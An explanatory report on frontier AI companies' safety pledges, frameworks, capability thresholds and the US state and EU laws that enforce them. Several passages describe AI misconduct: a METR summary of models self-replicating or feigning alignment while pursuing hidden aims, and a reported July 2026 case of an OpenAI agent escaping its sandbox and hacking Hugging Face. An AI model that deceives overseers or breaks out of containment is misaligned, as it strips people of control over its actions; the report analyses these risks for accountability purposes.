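# Safety commitments of frontier AI companies: safeguards, work with governments, and the evidence that promises are kept

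## What frontier AI companies have promised since 2023

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have publicly promised to look for dangerous abilities in each new model, strengthen their safeguards as those abilities grow, let governments and outside experts test the models, and report what goes wrong. In July 2023, seven US companies agreed to a well-known early set of commitments that the White House had brokered. Most such promises remain voluntary, although a few governments have since turned parts of them into law.

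A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time its developer builds it. A model at the frontier one year can be ordinary the next. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies made promises about models that equal or surpass the most advanced ones in general capability, according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) instead defines frontier AI by its potential danger, as highly capable AI that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A company some months behind the leaders could therefore build a model that meets the Oxford definition but not the Seoul one.

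### The risks

Misuse means a person using a model to do serious damage, and the standard examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Models can already carry out parts of a cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *Index* reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks without human guidance, and in some runs this cost under $50.

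Theft here means copying a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and make up the model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the company's filters and account bans don't apply, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

A model could also do harm that no user asked for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes two ways this could happen. A model might copy itself across servers and earn money to keep itself running, or it might appear to share its developers' aims while they are watching and secretly pursue others. Several companies also track whether a model can automate AI research at the level of a human expert, because that ability could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

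Companies give some of these risks more attention than others. Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven contain measures to secure model weights. METR's summary of the risks each policy covers explicitly lists misalignment or loss of control only for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI.

### Why the promises are conditional

When companies make promises about models they have not yet built, they tie each safeguard to an ability, promising to do Y if a model can do X. They do this because they do not know when a dangerous ability will appear, or in which model. Tying a safeguard to a date would therefore be arbitrary, and putting the heaviest safeguards on every model would burden many that pose no such danger.

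The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these "if-then commitments". In its example, if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer has to tighten its security, control how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time.

The X in the formula is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's policy has two levels. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it plans no release.

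The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out the same arrangement in 2023 under the name "responsible capability scaling". A company assesses its risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific measures at each one, and prepares to pause if those measures are not in place. Setting the response early also helps because the company makes the decision before it has a finished model and a competitor about to release one.

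These commitments depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but testers can seldom prove that a model is unable to do something. In practice, developers have often applied safeguards because they doubted that a model lacked an ability, without proof that it had one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, saying they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that further testing would show it had.

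### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies agreed to the White House's list on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from EPIC, a US privacy group. Eight more companies followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

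The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, two of which come under safety. First, before major public releases, companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. Second, companies would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

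Under security, the companies promised to protect unreleased weights, for instance by limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws. The other four commitments come under trust:

- give users a way to tell when audio or images come from an AI system;
- publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests behind it;
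- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The model-specific promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else on the market in mid-2023. The companies intended all the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Some promises called for outside oversight, but as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out, the text left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account. More importantly, the companies agreed to test for dangerous abilities and publish the results, but did not commit to any particular response if the tests went badly. A company could find that its model helped people build weapons, report this publicly, release the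 model anyway, and still keep most of its promises.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul summit

Safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them, filled that gap. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. By August 2024, METR could compare these two with a third, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many of these companies already had general policies on AI risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they have separate frameworks because conventional risk management may not be adequate for some extreme risks.

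The British and South Korean governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where they turned the idea into a common promise signed by sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai).

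The signatories reaffirmed all eight items of the White House list in nearly the same words. What they added was the missing response. Each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
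- lay down in advance what it would do if a model reached one.

If no measures could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to publish how they were carrying it out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking it.

Much of this helps readers hold a company to its word. AGORA's copy includes the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It may withhold details that would increase risk, or commercial secrets if the harm from disclosing them would outweigh the public benefit. It may also change its approach later if it announces the change and gives reasons.

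The companies that signed the Seoul agreement promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) signed days before the summit, which brought the total to twenty. By March, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing comparable.

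METR still counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from the same companies. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai, which had signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were not among the twenty signatories, had none either.

### Laws and new agreements

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul promises in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Some regulation followed from 2025, notably a code of practice under the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Legislation now uses the companies' own documents as a source and point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to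 June 2026, found that the most demanding bills in US states failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

The US government has continued to seek voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the latest, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

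Some older promises have weakened in the same period. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all watered down or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. It also noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk.

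### What most frameworks contain

METR's comparison breaks the twelve frameworks into nine elements. The table shows how many companies' frameworks contain each element, according to the December and March 2025 editions of the comparison.

| Element | What the company sets out | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
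| Security of model weights | Measures against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on what the model will do for users | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would stop a release because safeguards are not ready | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building the model | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that draws out the most the model can do, so that a low score means low ability | 7 | 7 |
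| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 10 | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | 12 |

Only six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI describe conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, so they could keep making a model more capable even if it was too dangerous to release, and it might still be stolen.

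METR's table records only whether a clause exists, which is a low standard. Between March and December 2025, xAI gained a tick for having a clause on halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's 2026 review found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Frameworks also differ in focus, with xAI and Magic relying heavily on standard test scores and Nvidia and Cohere concentrating on risks in particular fields of use. Bengio and colleagues add that few frameworks set numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have so far done little to assess whether companies comply.

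The only element that all twelve companies had from the start is a procedure for changing the policy, and they use it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, five of them from 2026. Checking whether a company kept a promise therefore requires knowing which version was in force at the time.

For each model, a company has to act on these promises in a rough order. It first has to detect any dangerous abilities, if possible during training, because some safeguards are triggered only when such an ability is found. It then has to guard against misuse, theft and the model's own behaviour, starting when its own staff use the model. Next, it has government bodies or independent evaluators test the model, since they may find problems its staff missed. It uses the results to decide whether to release the model, restrict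 it or hold it back. After release, it monitors for harm and reports any incidents and how it responded.

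## How to read a safety commitment and tell what binds the company

To judge whether a company kept a promise at any of these steps, a reader first has to work out what the company promised. Safety frameworks mix promises with long descriptions of practices and beliefs that commit the company to nothing. An outsider could catch a company breaking some of these promises, but others are too vague for anyone to do so. The wording also has legal consequences, because since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large AI developer that fails to follow its own framework.

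### Seven questions to ask of a clause

These questions work on any commitment, whether it stands in a pledge, a company policy or a law.

- Who must act? "We" could be anyone in the company, while a named officer or board can answer for a failure.
- What must they do? Publishing a document leaves a trace that outsiders can find. "Considering" something may leave none.
- What triggers the duty? Anyone can see a product launch, but only insiders can see a company conclude that a risk has grown.
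- By when? A company that has set no deadline can always answer that the work is still under way.
- Who decides whether the company has done enough? Often the company does.
- Which exceptions apply? They may sit in another section, or in the definition of a word.
- How can the text change? A company that can quietly delete a promise has promised little.

A commitment is verifiable if it is specific enough that someone outside the company could establish whether the company kept it. It helps to test a clause by imagining that the company has broken it and asking what an outsider would see. An outsider might notice a missing document, but if they would see no sign of the breach, the clause is not verifiable.

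### Three clauses from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains clauses of very different strength within a few pages of each other. The table applies the first six questions to three of these clauses.

| Question | Changing the framework (section 7.1) | Updating a model's safety report (section 4) | Consulting outside experts (section 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
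| Who acts? | OpenAI, with its legal staff overseeing the process | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What must it do? | Put the change before two boards, and publish the change with reasons | Update the report "as appropriate" after a new risk assessment | Nothing: it "may" seek their input |
| What is the trigger? | A "material" update | "Reasonable grounds" to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | None |
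| By when? | Within 30 days of the update | No deadline for the update, but a decision every six months on whether to make one | No deadline |
| Who decides? | OpenAI decides what is material, and anyone can check the publication | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Which exceptions? | Updates that are not material | Three, including a plan to release a more capable model within a month | None needed |

As for the seventh question, OpenAI can change all three clauses by following the procedure in section 7.1.

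An outsider can check the clause on changes by comparing two dated copies of the document. If the wording has changed materially and OpenAI publishes no explanation within 30 days, it has broken its promise. The company could argue that the change was not material, but readers could judge that for themselves from the two versions.

The clause on safety reports is much harder to check. OpenAI gives further training that changes a model's abilities, new integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident as examples of what might undermine its earlier judgement of the model. An outsider might hear about an incident, but could not tell whether OpenAI regarded it as "reasonable grounds". The six-monthly duty is only to *determine whether* to update the report, so OpenAI could satisfy it by deciding to do nothing. A company that releases models often could also rely on the exception for planned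 releases for much of the year. The clause applies only to models that come under the EU's AI Act.

The clause on outside experts in OpenAI's framework does not bind the company. Under it, OpenAI "may" use independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards when a model nears a new level of risk, and expert opinions for its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on such decisions. It could therefore consult nobody and still follow its framework.

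### How the verb changes what an outsider can check

The verb in the 30-day promise determines what counts as a breach. If OpenAI says it *will* publish its reasons within 30 days, a missing explanation on day 31 is a breach. If it says it *aims to* publish them, proving a breach would require internal records showing that the company never tried. If it says it *may* publish them, it can publish nothing and still be in compliance.

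OpenAI does not use "aim to" in this framework, but it often uses the plain present tense, which is easy to mistake for a promise. For example, it says that "Model execution is sandboxed", meaning that models run in a closed-off environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The escape does not make OpenAI's statement false, because OpenAI was describing its setup without promising that the sandbox would hold.

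Vague adjectives and adverbs can also weaken a clause. The firmest-looking safety rule in the framework is that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently" reduce the risk. OpenAI attaches no number to either word. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test results and expert opinion. An outsider who thought the decision unwise could therefore hardly call it a breach. Relying on judgment may well be sensible, though, given how imperfect the tests are.

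### How twelve frameworks scored

Other companies write this way too. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover finding, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check their judgements.

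Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Vague wording was one of the main reasons for the low scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Companies also tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of naming them in advance. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

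The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have had decades of practice, and that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. To see how much companies could already do, they combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

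The defence is more convincing for risk analysis and evaluation than for governance. Even the combined best practices score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. In governance they score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Companies can appoint an executive responsible for risk and involve internal auditors without any new science, yet the median score for such an executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

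The percentages measure written frameworks, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. They also depend on the criteria used, and a company could reasonably question whether a framework for AI should resemble one for a nuclear plant. A score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic has done a third of what safety requires. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

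### From voluntary pledge to statute

Even a precisely worded promise may have no legal force. No regulator can fine a company for breaking a voluntary pledge, such as the Seoul commitments or the White House accord. A company that breaks one risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of the government that asked for the pledge.

A published policy, such as a safety framework, is usually more detailed, but the company can rewrite or drop it unless a law requires it. The company still has to be careful about what it tells the public, because general laws against misleading business practices apply to AI developers too.

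A code of practice tied to law falls between a company policy and a statute. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act, and signing is one way to show that they meet those duties.

A statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not it agreed. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), statutes in California and New York give legal force to promises that companies write for themselves, and Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

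| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Companies with framework duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Providers of such models in the EU, with no minimum revenue |
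| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, and the totals include the computing power a developer uses to modify a model after its original training. The EU figures and dates come from the Act as adopted in 2024.

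### California's SB 53

California's governor approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The words "comply with" make the company's own policy legally binding, and a later section makes the company liable to a fine if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

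The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security of model weights, and risks from internal use of the models. The company must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the state does not tell it which thresholds to choose or which safeguards to apply. Companies that promise more therefore take on more legal risk, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer the word "may". Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

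The law's definitions also limit what a framework has to cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company could ignore a promise about election interference and argue that it was never part of the framework the law requires.

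Three other provisions make it easier to hold a company to account even if its framework is weak. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outsiders, but it must disclose for each new model whether outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Finally, because most breaches would happen out of public view, the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

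The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, although a company could face several fines at once. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, so a member of the public who spots a broken promise can complain but cannot ask a court to impose a fine. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

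### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

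Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's SB 53 word for word, including the requirement that a company comply with its own framework. But SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference could matter a good deal. A company that says only that it "may" consult outside experts has arguably described an approach, but it would struggle to show that it had described in detail how it handles outside assessment.

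New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules under it. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they must cover the office's running costs. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

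### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A provider that signs the code of practice agrees to write a safety and security framework that meets the code's criteria and to give it to the EU's AI Office. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them.

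The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code itself. But a signatory that ignores its own framework loses its simplest evidence of compliance, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. The fines can also be much larger than those under the American laws. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

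Under the EU arrangement, officials can check more than the public can, because the AI Office receives the framework itself and outsiders may see only a summary.

### How OpenAI wrote for these laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of such a summary. OpenAI designates the document as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the separate framework it maintains under the EU code. Its subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and another subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for complying with the code. OpenAI does not mention New York.

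Statutes influenced the wording of OpenAI's framework. Its description of "loss of control" includes conduct that would amount to "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, and SB 53 lists the same crimes. The 30-day deadline for publishing changes and the promise to review the framework at least every 12 months also match duties in SB 53. The law therefore requires OpenAI to keep some of the promises that are easiest to check.

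The document sets out three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release addresses that risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI describes what a model at each tier could do, but does not assign particular safeguards to each tier. It says it fits its safeguards to a model's abilities "as appropriate".

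OpenAI has kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it announced the new document, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). One of these is the rule that models at the "Critical" level need adequate safeguards even during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has an explicit rule against deploying a model that is too risky, but no equally explicit rule about when to stop developing one.

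Keeping two documents has an advantage for safety, because a company can set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short. But it may also leave the stronger promises outside the framework that California can enforce, though how far outside is uncertain. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to the older one for details of how it makes deployment decisions. The Attorney General could therefore argue that at least those details belong to the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything OpenAI says about catastrophic risk, including in the Preparedness Framework.

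### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it, which the company disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). After the Hugging Face hack, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the hack anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. His office says it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

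California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

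Under the older laws, Bonta can also seek remedies that SB 53 does not provide. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework. It also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a company can follow its framework fully and still face a suit of this kind.

Officials have not yet decided how much detail a framework needs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the design choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risk. New York's new office will have to decide the same thing from January, under a statute that already calls for detail. A clause saying that a company "may" consult outside experts would be a good first test of how much detail either state expects.

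## Deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards

Staff test a model on safer tasks and judge from the results whether it has reached a capability threshold, because nobody can measure this directly. If they underestimate the model, the company may release it with too little protection and still believe it has followed its policy.

### How an assessment works

An assessment starts with a threat model, which is a specific account of how harm could occur. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, and OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion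 under this framework because persuasion did not meet the conditions. It moved nuclear weapons to a research list, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting.

The company then works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each one is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes the company can foresee.

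Next, staff build tests for those abilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to its release. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower and more expensive work, such as having specialists probe the model or running a laboratory study.

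Testers also have to find out the most the model can do. Released models are trained to refuse many dangerous requests, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version without that training. They choose the most capable settings and give the model tools and software for working through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers may also retrain the model, as an attacker could. People may still find better methods after release, so OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a "lower bound" on what the model can do.

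Staff then compare the results with the threshold and may leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company decides the model is still far from that level, it may respond by moving the alert threshold.

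Finally, the company has to judge the test results and record its decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. Anthropic publishes its findings on each new model in a system card, which covers the model's safety tests and safeguards. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report on all its public models. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the risk report.

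### Ruling an ability in or out

Testers usually find it much harder to get good evidence that a model lacks an ability (ruling it out) than good evidence that the model has it (ruling it in). A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test plainly has that ability, but if it fails a hundred times, someone with better tools might still succeed with it. For biological weapons, even ruling an ability in is difficult, because testers cannot ask beginners to build a weapon and see whether the model helps.

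When it is unclear whether a model needs stronger safeguards, companies often apply them anyway, as several did in 2025. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model can help beginners make known weapons, and it has treated its recent models as if they can. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had the highest level of cyber ability. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. Google DeepMind has written this uncertainty into one of its thresholds. A model reaches the company's level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without further safeguards, could significantly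 undermine human control.

Companies have good reason to add safeguards before they are sure a model needs them, because a missing filter could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, which is far worse than hindering some legitimate biologists and security researchers. Caution also takes little extra work once a company has built the safeguards for an earlier model. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place.

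This is sensible for safety, but outsiders learn less about what the model can do. It also works best when the safeguard causes little disruption. If a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and no company would readily do that on suspicion alone.

### The thresholds of three companies

The table summarises the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, and in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, but the company still applied them to Astra in September 2026.

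| Company and level | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them; or can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new ones | No threshold in this policy | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
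| OpenAI, High | Gives beginners "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong "mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process of making a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or makes a generation's progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
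| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; or it can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" improving AI, at similar cost |

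Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's include radiological and nuclear ones. Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also had a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

The companies use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. When judging help to beginners, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes access to the best models of 2023. All three baselines are fixed in the past, so a model can cross a threshold even if a competitor already sells an equally helpful model.

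Suppose a model could help a trained virologist design a new pathogen, but made mistakes that only one of the world's leading specialists would notice. OpenAI might class the model as Critical, because it enables an expert to develop a new threat. Anthropic could conclude that the model had not crossed its threshold, because even a well-funded team would need such a specialist. Google DeepMind would look at what groups with modest resources could do with the model, so one that was useful only to a rich state's weapons programme might not reach the company's critical level.

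The companies' thresholds differ most on cybersecurity. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. If a model could find and exploit flaws automatically, but defenders used it to fix those flaws just as fast, OpenAI would still class it as High, but Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that it added no severe harm.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it has no equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" label for Astra. Anthropic nevertheless called Mythos 5.1 its strongest model yet in cybersecurity, and it restricts who can use the model's cyber abilities. It reports its cyber tests in a separate chapter of the system card. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that companies can find it hard to set cyber thresholds and to judge whether a model has reached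 them.

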